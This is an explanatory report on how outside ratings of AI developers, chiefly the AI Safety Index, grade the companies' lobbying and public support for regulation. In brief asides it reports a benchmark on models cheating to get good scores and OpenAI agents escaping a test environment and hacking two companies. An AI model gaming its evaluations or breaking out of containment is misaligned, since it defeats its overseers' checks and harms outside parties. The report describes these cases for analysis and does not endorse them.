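# How ratings of AI companies assess their public support for regulation

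## Who rates AI companies, and why do they look at lobbying?

Since 2023, several groups outside the AI industry have published ratings of AI developers, the companies that build and release their own advanced general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The raters list what a responsible developer should do, gather evidence on whether each company does it, and assign a grade or score. Most of the listed practices are technical or managerial, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release and protecting employees who report problems. Some raters also look at what a company does when a legislature proposes to make such practices compulsory.

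### Publishers and readers

The raters are non-profits, university researchers and at least one person working alone. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is also a party to the debate. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* says it "has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk". SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates the companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will identify and handle severe risks. Zach Stein-Perlman built two sites, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, and last updated both in September 2025. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

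These efforts use one another's work. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators on safety frameworks and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and it builds on AI Lab Watch's record of which companies publish safety research. So two ratings may agree about a company partly because they share a source.

Journalists are the index's most visible readers, and corporate buyers are another audience. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* calls it "more useful as a vendor-governance benchmark than a product ranking". It is harder to tell whether the companies themselves pay attention. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting "internal discussions" at the companies, but he has an interest in saying so, and the article quotes no company that confirms it.

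No law requires AI developers to cooperate with these ratings. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute sent a questionnaire to nine companies for its index. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, replied, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Reviewers still grade companies that do not reply, using public evidence, and they also consider whether a company replied. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The edition published in July 2026 covers evidence up to 3 June and was still the one on the institute's home page at the start of December.

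### Panels, scorecards and disclosure indexes

In an expert panel, staff collect the evidence and outside specialists turn it into grades. Six academics and the founder of a youth campaign for AI regulation graded the 2026 AI Safety Index. They read evidence on 37 indicators (an indicator is one item on which a rating gathers evidence about a company) and gave letter grades in six domains, or groups of indicators. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count, so they could take account of things nobody foresaw when the list was written. An outsider cannot rebuild a grade from the evidence, because the reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps each reviewer's marks confidential.

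The publisher of a points scorecard instead fixes the criteria and their weights in advance, awards points on each criterion and adds them up, as Stein-Perlman did at AI Lab Watch and SaferAI does for safety frameworks. A reader who thinks a criterion counts for too much can change its weight and recalculate the total. The result still depends on the publisher's judgement in choosing the weights.

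The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much AI developers tell the public. It scores them out of 100 on matters such as training data, computing power and monitoring after release. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. Part of the fall may be because the researchers added new criteria and companies in 2025. A high score is not evidence that a model is safe, since a company could score well by publishing full details of a careless process.

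Companies rank differently depending on the method. Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index, with a C+, but was mid-table for transparency in 2025, alongside Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. IBM had the standout transparency score, 95, but is not in the AI Safety Index, which covers nine companies at or near the front of the field. xAI and DeepSeek both got an F in the safety index and did badly on transparency too, with xAI scoring 14 and DeepSeek scoring low, according to Exame.

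Some of these methods suit lobbying better than others. A panel can weigh a senator's hearing or a campaign donation without a rule set in advance, but a scorecard requires deciding beforehand how many points an endorsement is worth. A disclosure index could give a company credit for publishing its positions on bills, but it would have to give the same credit whichever side the company took.

### How a company influences a law

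The plainest way for a company to take a position on regulation is a public statement, such as a blog post or an open letter. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed a California AI safety bill in 2024 with a post on X. A company can also respond to a government consultation. In its 2025 response on the US AI Action Plan, Google called for federal leadership and warned that state rules could hinder innovation. Testimony before a legislature is more formal, and people tend to remember it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged the Senate in 2023 to adopt federal licensing and external audits. Two years later, as the Future of Life Institute records, he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

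In some state legislatures, an organisation can file a registered position, which is a formal stance on a bill, such as "Support if Amended" or "Oppose Unless Amended". In California, committee staff list a bill's supporters and opponents in their analysis, so members see them before they vote.

Lobbying means contact with lawmakers or officials, by staff or hired agents, to change or stop a rule. Much of this happens out of public view. In 2023 OpenAI lobbied EU officials for lighter requirements on models such as GPT-4, and the public learned the details because *TIME* reporters obtained the documents through freedom-of-information requests.

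Companies also act through trade associations, which they fund to speak and lobby for their industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked the governor to veto it. He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

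Then there is election money. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman set up with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has raised more than $125 million to fight what it regards as burdensome AI regulation. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that favours AI guardrails. (OpenAI's head of global affairs says the company itself does not directly fund any super PAC.)

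This list describes the United States best. In China, a company may influence rules by helping to draft them, as Alibaba did with the binding national standard for labelling AI-generated content.

What an outsider can find out varies a good deal between channels, and between the US and the EU.

| Channel | Public record in the US | Public record in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The company's own site and the press | The same |
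| Consultation reply | Federal agencies post comments online | The Commission posts replies on its consultation site |
| Testimony | Congress publishes witnesses' written statements | Parliament streams and archives committee hearings |
| Registered position | None in Congress; California prints positions in bill analyses, and Illinois posts "witness slips" | No equivalent |
| Private lobbying | Quarterly federal reports give spending, subjects and bill numbers | The Transparency Register gives yearly cost estimates and the files a company follows; Commissioners and senior officials publish their meetings |
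| Trade association | The association files its own reports; what each member paid mostly stays private | The association has its own register entry |
| Election spending | Super PACs report donors and spending; many politically active non-profits need not name donors | No super PACs; rules on donations differ by country |

The largest gap in raters' evidence is on private lobbying. A report under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act shows that a company lobbied on a given bill, but the law does not require the company to disclose which side it took or how much it spent on each bill. Raters have to learn the company's side from other sources, usually a statement, a leaked or published letter, or a newspaper. The Future of Life Institute relies on such sources, and its 2026 evidence sheet on AI law cites no entries from US or European lobbying registers.

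### The case for counting politics

The institute gives reviewers a sheet that explains why it looks at policy engagement, its term for all of a company's efforts to shape AI safety law, for or against. It argues that developers can offer governments technical expertise and credibility that few others have, and that their conduct on particular rules can indicate which of them "take a proactive stance on raising the bar for sensible protections".

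Another reason to look at lobbying is that companies can go back on voluntary promises. According to the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels. A company can't rewrite a law as it can its own pledge, so helping to pass one gives up some freedom to change course later. Its stance on a bill might therefore reveal something that its safety policy does not. The institute also found that reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and legislative stance. If so, a rater who read only the messages would be misled.

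An opposing view is that a safety rating should measure safety practice, not politics. Some evaluations avoid politics, though they test models rather than companies. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks of how models behave as autonomous agents. On one of them, which measures how often a model cheats to get a good score, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Such figures are much easier to defend than a judgment about a company's motives for lobbying state lawmakers. But they cannot show whether the company would accept an outside audit, or what it would do if a legislature demanded one.

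### The laws in question

Developers' statements and actions on regulation often concern the same few measures. The status of these measures in December 2026 was as follows.

- EU AI Act: in force since August 2024, with duties that phase in over several years; the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
- California SB 1047: would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
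- California SB 53: signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026; developers must publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days.
- New York RAISE Act: Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, the date given in Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026); it takes effect on 1 January 2027.
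- Illinois SB 315: takes effect at the start of 2027, with requirements similar to California's plus independent audits of compliance.
- California SB 813: a 2025 bill under which the state would approve independent bodies to certify AI safety.
- California AB 1405: a 2025 bill to enrol AI auditors with the state.

SB 813 and AB 1405 lapsed if they had not passed by 31 August 2026, the last day for votes in their legislative session. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a November survey of comparable state laws, lists only SB 53 for California. That is weak evidence that SB 813 failed and almost no evidence about AB 1405, a narrower bill.

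The New York law, for example, applies to developers of frontier models, defined as those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, the maximum first fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

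No federal statute yet overrides (or "preempts") the state laws. The closest proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. As first written, it would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws standing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing *Politico*, reports that she may take it forward without Obernolte. Democrats will hold the House majority from January.

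## What counts as public support for regulation?

Public support for regulation covers any open act by a company in favour of binding rules on AI. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI published a blog post asking Congress for mandatory national rules on AI safety. The post counts as public support, although it did not mention the FRONTIER Act, which had been before the House since July, or any other federal bill. Anthropic's $20 million gift to a group that campaigns for binding AI rules also counts. A rater who gives both acts the same credit is treating a blog post as equal to a large donation.

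Four tests help to tell a costly commitment from a free one.

- Specificity: did the company name a bill, or describe a rule precisely enough that an outsider could later check whether it kept to its position?
- Timing: did it speak while legislators could still amend the bill or vote it down?
- Bindingness: would the measure let someone outside the company compel it to act?
- Cost to the speaker: what does the company give up, in money, freedom or allies, by taking the position or by living under the rule?

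Economists call this reasoning costly signalling. An observer can learn something about a company from an act only if a company with different intentions would find the act too costly to copy. Any company can say that AI needs rules, whatever its intentions. Cost is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, because a rule that burdens the company supporting it may burden its competitors more.

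### From a general call to a donation

The forms of support below run roughly from the one that commits a company least to the one that commits it most.

1. A general call for rules. Sam Altman gave the best-known example in 2023, when he told senators that the US should license the developers of very capable AI. He had no bill to endorse, and the testimony cost OpenAI little except some embarrassment later, when he argued the opposite.

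2. A proposal of the company's own. In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for a federal law under the title *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Qualified third parties would test models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder. A written proposal takes work, and it gives critics something to hold the company to. But the company chooses the terms, and no legislator has to take them up.

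3. Support for a voluntary code. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would sign the EU's Code of Practice, a list of practices by which developers can show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is optional, but the duties in the Act are not, so a signature mostly adds detail to obligations that the company already has. It does cost something, since Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI also put its signature to use. In an August letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) cited its plan to sign as a reason for the state to avoid duplicate requirements.

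4. Conditional support for a bill. Anthropic offered this on SB 1047 in 2024. The company risks looking insincere if legislators make the changes it wants and it still holds back. Until then it can walk away at little cost.

5. Endorsement after passage. OpenAI endorsed four California bills in September 2026, when the legislature had already passed them. The governor could still have vetoed them, as he vetoed SB 1047, so the endorsement was not worthless. But the company had not helped to find a single vote.

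6. Endorsement before the vote. Anthropic backed SB 53 in September 2025, days before the legislature's final vote. An early endorser annoys the companies and trade associations that are lobbying the other way. It also gives up bargaining power, because the bill's author no longer has to offer it anything.

7. Money spent to get rules passed. Anthropic's donation to Public First Action is the clearest example, and Anthropic also says that it intends to put money behind its June proposals. An outsider can read the price directly, and the company cannot get the money back.

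This order is only a rule of thumb. A donation is expensive but vague, since the donor does not say which rule it is meant to support. A detailed proposal that would let an agency block the company's own models could well be better evidence of support than a late endorsement of a mild bill. Voluntary codes are also hard to place because they are not binding rules. The Future of Life Institute's index has one set of indicators for voluntary commitments and a separate indicator for policy engagement.

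### What a label on a bill permits

An organisation that registers a position in California can attach a condition to it. Three AI developers chose three different labels for SB 1047.

Anthropic registered a "Support if Amended" position on SB 1047. An organisation with this position offers to support a bill if legislators make certain changes, and it is not a supporter until they do. In the meantime, it can say publicly that it shares the bill's aims while its staff press for a narrower text. It also doesn't have to endorse the amended bill. Anthropic's final position was neutral. It told the governor that the amended bill was substantially better and that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but that it was not certain of this.

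Meta registered "Concerns", the loosest of the three positions. It lets an organisation object to parts of the bill without asking legislators to defeat it. The organisation can keep lobbying for changes without joining the list of opponents, and it has not promised to drop its objections if legislators meet them.

Google registered its position on the bill as "Oppose Unless Amended". An organisation with this position opposes the bill and commits to dropping its opposition if it gets the changes it wants, but does not commit to supporting the amended bill.

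Two companies that want identical amendments could file "Support if Amended" and "Oppose Unless Amended", and the difference would show only if legislators refused the amendments. The first company could then say nothing, while the second would already have told them to vote no. A rater who treats "Support if Amended" as half an endorsement is probably giving the company too much credit, and would learn more from what the company does after the bill is amended. Labels also go out of date, because a company files one on a particular text and the bill that reaches the governor may be quite different.

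### Altman's testimony and OpenAI's call for national rules

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would set up a new federal agency to license AI development above some level of capability. The agency could withdraw the licence from a developer that broke safety standards, and independent experts would audit the models. He described a rule, a trigger (though he did not say where the threshold should lie) and an enforcer. His statement was strong on the first and third tests but weak on the other two, because Congress was not considering such a bill and OpenAI gave up nothing by speaking. That year, OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules in the EU.

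In May 2025, Sam Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that a requirement for government approval would be "disastrous". The simpler reading is that he had changed his mind, or at least his position, since his 2023 testimony, when he proposed a licence that an agency could take away. A defender could argue that a licence for a handful of the largest projects is narrower than government approval of every release, and that competition from China looked more serious by 2025. But a licence is still a form of government approval. Either way, the 2023 testimony had little consequence for OpenAI, because nobody had turned it into a bill that the company would then have had to fight.

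By 2026 OpenAI was asking for rules again. In June it published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), a plan to build a federal framework out of the state safety laws and to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, noted that the blueprint came out a day after a White House executive order on AI, in the week that Altman was meeting congressional leaders. The blueprint would also override state laws, which some people regard as the opposite of regulation. In August OpenAI went further and asked California to add requirements to SB 53, as Fortune (2026) reported.

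The September call came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the country needs "mandatory, capability-based national regulation that can evolve as the technology does". Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the call to incidents in which OpenAI's own agents had gone rogue. Lehane wanted common testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and stronger cybersecurity, all aimed at the few laboratories that build the most capable systems. These would clearly include OpenAI, so he was calling for regulation of his own company.

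Lehane's request was still weaker than Altman's in 2023, because he did not ask for a licence or for an agency with the power to stop a release. He wanted governments to agree on "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop", but he did not say where the bars should be or who would enforce them. He also wrote that OpenAI would "expect to support legislation that materially raises the safety bar", which leaves OpenAI to decide which bills do. Within days, this statement could be tested against another text, a Senate draft. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described the draft as including a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block models and an override of state laws.

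In the same post, OpenAI was much more specific about California, endorsing four bills by number: SB 813 on independent safety assessors, AB 1405 on AI auditors, SB 1119 on chatbots used by children, and AB 1864 on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Lehane admitted that the company had not endorsed some of them before and had changed its view because of the recent jump in capabilities.

Of the four bills, only SB 1119, which would require parental controls, risk assessments and audits for companion chatbots, looks like a direct burden on a company in OpenAI's business. AB 1864 puts its duties on gene-synthesis companies and AB 1405 puts them on auditors. SB 813, as Lehane describes it, would set up a process for approving assessors. All four had passed the legislature, so SB 813 and AB 1405 met the 31 August deadline, though the governor may still have vetoed them.

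Lehane also wrote in 2026 that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. The bill was before the legislature in August 2025, when the company sent its letter about duplicate requirements. A rater who took the 2026 statement at face value would credit OpenAI with endorsing the bill before the vote. Raters can avoid this mistake by recording the date of each statement.

### Calls to slow down

Several statements in 2026 were about the pace of AI development, which is harder to regulate than testing or reporting. It helps to ask whether each statement included a rule, a condition that would trigger it, and someone to enforce it.

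In June, Anthropic and OpenAI said within days of each other that they endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. The Future of Life Institute found that all of these statements came with heavy conditions. A pause would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company committed to pausing first, and none defined what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would judge.

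There is a reasonable case for the conditions. A company that stops alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead, and countries also make arms-control promises that depend on what the other side does. But such a promise is useful only if people can tell when its conditions have been met. Without a defined trigger or anyone to judge whether it has been met, no company could ever be in breach, so the statements don't commit companies to anything.

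On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional ways to control the speed of automated AI development. thezvi reports in the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

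The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". But the signatories wanted only the tools for a slowdown, in case one ever became necessary. The letter is evidence of what many staff think, but it is only a general call for regulation, because a government could do everything in it without binding any company.

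Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI developers have to make their models more capable at a slower rate. He proposed three steps:

- every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress;
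- democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other companies. He was asking for a rule, and outsiders can check whether Anthropic has kept its own commitment. The evaluators would verify and report, but he did not propose giving them the power to stop anything. The second step had no figures, and he said that parts of it were legally difficult and would need government help, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

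Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" but made no commitment on behalf of xAI. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judged that neither reply was a full endorsement of the plan, which seems fair.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that there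 is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing.

Signing the accord is not support for regulation, because the accord is not binding. The signatories conceded only that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, an article in the conservative outlet The Western Journal. The article presents the accord as a way to avoid heavy regulation. A company could sign for that reason, or because it wanted the audits and thought that a law was out of reach, and the reason cannot be known from its signature alone. Amodei welcomed the accord but pointed out that if a single company backs out of voluntary promises, it can put the public at risk.

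He made that point on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which he called "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". The law would rest on five principles. Companies would have to assess risks before training models, using them internally or releasing them. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. The authorities could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay. Amodei also wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and companies that comply with it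 to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

| Statement in 2026 | Rule | Trigger | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| June: Anthropic and OpenAI on a pause | None; companies would stop together | Undefined | Undefined |
| 28 July: "Pacing the Frontier" | None; government help to build tools | None; the tools come first | None |
| 9 September: OpenAI's call | Testing, independent assessment, incident reporting | Capability, with no level given | Not named |
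| 12 September: Amodei's essay | Outside evaluators in every frontier company | Limits on pace, for companies to agree | Evaluators who verify and report |
| 29 September: White House accord | None; voluntary controls and audits | None | Each company's own board committee |
| 30 November: Amodei's second essay | Five requirements for a federal law | Capability limits passed without matching safeguards | Government, with power to block |

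Of these, only the November essay includes a rule, a trigger and an enforcer that could stop a company. Anthropic also acted on parts of it. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei denied that a security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also plans to try its own 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants Congress to impose. The gap is not necessarily hypocrisy, because a company that thinks a long wait is right may still be unwilling to wait alone, which is a good reason to want a law. A voluntary delay is a real expense, but Anthropic can drop it, and it has already weakened one pledge to pause.

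The essay does less well on specificity, because it only outlines the rules that would bind Anthropic itself, and those rules had no bill number. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the bills Amodei did ask Congress to pass are the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts, which concern exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These are named measures before a sitting Congress, so they easily pass the tests of specificity and timing. But they would bind the companies that sell the hardware, and they would slow down Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

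thezvi supports most of the proposals and doubts that they would bite. A company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports with a document written for the regulator while it worked from another one. By his account Anthropic has already done something like this, with one framework for SB 53 and a separate safety policy of its own. He also says that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

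Others think the proposals ask for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Casar responded to the essay by saying that laws are better than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei considers pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". So Anthropic supports a strict law but rejects a stricter one, and a rater has to decide which of the two to grade it against.

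*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's call for regulation was poorly received outside Anthropic. That may matter less than Democrats taking control of both houses in January. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. These requirements partly overlap with Amodei's principles and Lehane's request. If Trahan brings the bill forward, both companies can endorse it by name before any vote.

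## How does the AI Safety Index grade policy engagement?

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index treats policy engagement as one of 37 indicators. Reviewers consider it when they choose a company's letter grade for a broader domain, Information Sharing and Public Messaging, which counts towards the company's overall grade. The Index gives no separate grade for a company's stance on regulation, so readers have to work back through the method to estimate how much lobbying affected the overall grade.

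The figures below come from the Summer 2026 edition, the fourth so far. It was still the latest at the start of December 2026, but the Future of Life Institute publishes two editions a year and released the last winter edition in early December 2025, so a new one may appear within weeks. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that few of the eight companies' letter grades in the December 2025 edition rose above a C. The summer reviewers could not consider OpenAI's September call for national rules, Amodei's two essays or the White House accord, which all came later.

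### From evidence to grade

The institute's staff first choose the indicators. Of the 37, they kept 35 from the previous edition, including policy engagement. The two new ones, on safety incidents and military use, are in a different domain, Current Harms.

The AI Safety Index selects companies based on the model rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard, as of 11 April 2026, and on whether they are still investing in advanced models. It also includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The resulting list of nine leaves out organisations that spend heavily on AI politics but do not build advanced models. For example, Andreessen Horowitz, which co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future, gets no grade.

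Staff then collect evidence, preferring a company's own documents and adding news reports, outside research and replies to a survey. The survey has 34 questions: 16 on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release, three on the company's internal use of its models, and nine on safety practices and teams. It has no section on policy positions, so the evidence on policy engagement comes from desk research. The advantage is that a company cannot improve its record on regulation by describing it favourably in a questionnaire. But staff also miss the chance to get a public answer, which would be hard to retract, about which bills each company took a side on and through whom.

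On 3 June staff sent the evidence to seven volunteer reviewers. They include computer scientists such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and governance specialists such as Robert Trager of Oxford, who was new to the panel. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, so fewer than seven may have graded Information Sharing. The institute does not publish how many reviewers graded each domain.

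Each reviewer gives each company one letter grade per domain and can add a short comment. Individual indicators don't get grades. Staff convert the letters into numbers and average them across reviewers to get a score for each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

For each domain, staff also give reviewers a list of relevant requirements from the EU's Code of Practice and from the California, New York and Illinois laws. The institute calls this list context, and reviewers may ignore it. Even so, laws that several of these companies opposed now help reviewers judge what a responsible company should do.

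### What counts as policy engagement

The institute defines the indicator as a company's "involvement in proactively shaping or responding to laws and regulations concerning AI safety". It accepts these kinds of evidence:

- public statements;
- replies to government consultations;
- testimony and other official responses;
- membership of trade associations or coalitions that lobby on safety;
- work on drafting regulations and technical standards.

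Staff included election spending although it is not on the list. The 2026 evidence covers Anthropic's donation to Public First Action and the super PAC that OpenAI's co-founder helped set up.

The definition covers opposition as well as support, since a company that fights a safety bill is "responding to" it just as much as one that endorses it. For some other indicators, the institute's staff also describe best practice, sometimes in detail. On whistleblowing culture, for instance, they want an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of a company's employees agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. They describe no best practice for policy engagement, so reviewers have to infer what good conduct looks like from the institute's reasons for including the indicator and from the domain's grading scale.

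Policy engagement is the only one of the domain's ten indicators listed under public policy. Five others cover voluntary commitments, two cover technical documents, and two cover risks and incidents.

But the Index counts some evidence about regulation under other indicators. Altman's 2023 Senate testimony and his 2025 reversal appear under an indicator on how leaders talk about extreme risk. Signing the EU's Code of Practice and endorsing the Superintelligence Statement each have their own indicator. The Statement, an open letter of October 2025, demands a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. Signing it is public support for very strict regulation, since a ban would be binding. The only leader of a graded company who had signed was Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Z.ai.

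Staff list Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 under policy engagement and again under Governance and Accountability because the law protects whistleblowers. A single endorsement can therefore raise a company's grade in two domains.

### How the evidence has changed

The Future of Life Institute has widened the range of evidence since the July 2025 edition. That edition presented the evidence in a grid of seven companies and three topics: the EU AI Act, US state regulation, and federal preemption of state laws. Staff had found no public information for nine of the 21 cells. These were all three cells for both DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), two for xAI, and one for Anthropic.

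For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute added Alibaba to the companies it grades and began to consider SB 53 and the drafting of technical standards. The last change let the index include work by Chinese companies. DeepSeek had helped to draft a voluntary national standard on generative AI security, which does not mention frontier risks, and Alibaba had helped with the labelling standard. The institute's staff did not record any separate action by Z.ai.

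Counting this drafting work makes sense because Chinese companies have few public disputes over bills to take part in. The institute warns reviewers that a shortage of voluntary promises from these companies may reflect different "channels for policy engagement". Without the drafting work, their cells in the grid would be empty, mainly because China has no equivalent of a California committee hearing. But helping to draft a standard is weak evidence that a company wants strict rules, since it may join a drafting group to keep the standard loose, and the list of drafters doesn't show each company's aims.

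Staff also shortened the older entries when they carried them forward. The edits made the record blander, though they did not all help the same company. In July 2025 staff wrote that changes to SB 1047 influenced by Anthropic had "softened key provisions" of the bill, but by December the entry credited Anthropic with actively shaping the final version. They removed mentions of OpenAI's push to delay transparency requirements and limit liability in the EU. They also removed mentions of Anthropic's lobbying against a federal bill that would have overridden state AI laws, which had counted in Anthropic's favour.

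Many of the shortened entries lost their links to sources. The 2026 edition gives no citation for Google DeepMind's opposition to SB 1047, while the July 2025 grid linked the same claim to a letter and an article. A reviewer checking the claim would have had to find the evidence from a year before.

### The grading scale

Reviewers get a description of what each letter grade means in each domain. In the Information Sharing domain, every description combines a company's openness and cooperation with its position on regulation. The quotations below give the institute's wording on regulation and messaging.

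| Grade | Openness and cooperation | Regulation and messaging |
|---|---|---|
| A | Detailed, verifiable disclosures; full cooperation with outside evaluators | "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards" |
| B | Clear information on key matters; takes part in outside processes | "publicly supports most safety initiatives while maintaining some self-interest" |
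| C | Limited or selective information; takes part in some outside efforts | "adopts mixed or neutral positions on safety regulation" |
| D | Little meaningful information; limited or inconsistent cooperation | "messaging downplays risks or discourages stronger oversight" |
| F | Withheld or distorted information; no credible cooperation | "messaging actively undermines safety regulation or misleads the public on risk" |

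Only an A requires a company to push for stronger standards in a legislature. A grade of B requires support for "safety initiatives", which could include voluntary ones, so a company might earn it without backing a bill. Neutrality fits a C, so a company that keeps quiet about a bill scores higher than one that argues against it.

The grade descriptions cover both openness and regulation, and they are easy to apply when a company's record is similar on both. Anthropic is open about its models and has endorsed safety bills, so it fits an A or a B on either measure. A company that publishes a great deal but opposes safety laws could match the B description on openness and the D description on regulation. The institute has no rule for combining the two and leaves the choice to each reviewer.

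A reviewer who used only the right-hand column would give Google DeepMind and Meta a D, or an F if the reviewer were severe, because both opposed SB 1047 and favoured national rules over state ones. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and later endorsed Illinois's SB 315, so a C would be reasonable. xAI has taken almost no positions and would also get a C. Two of these companies actually received much better grades.

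### How far one indicator can move the score

Each of the six domains counts for a sixth of the overall score. If a reviewer weights the ten indicators in Information Sharing equally, policy engagement counts for 1/60 of the total. Grades run from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A, so a company that went from the worst possible conduct on regulation to the best would gain about 0.067 points. Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI (2.66 to 2.28) is nearly six times as large.

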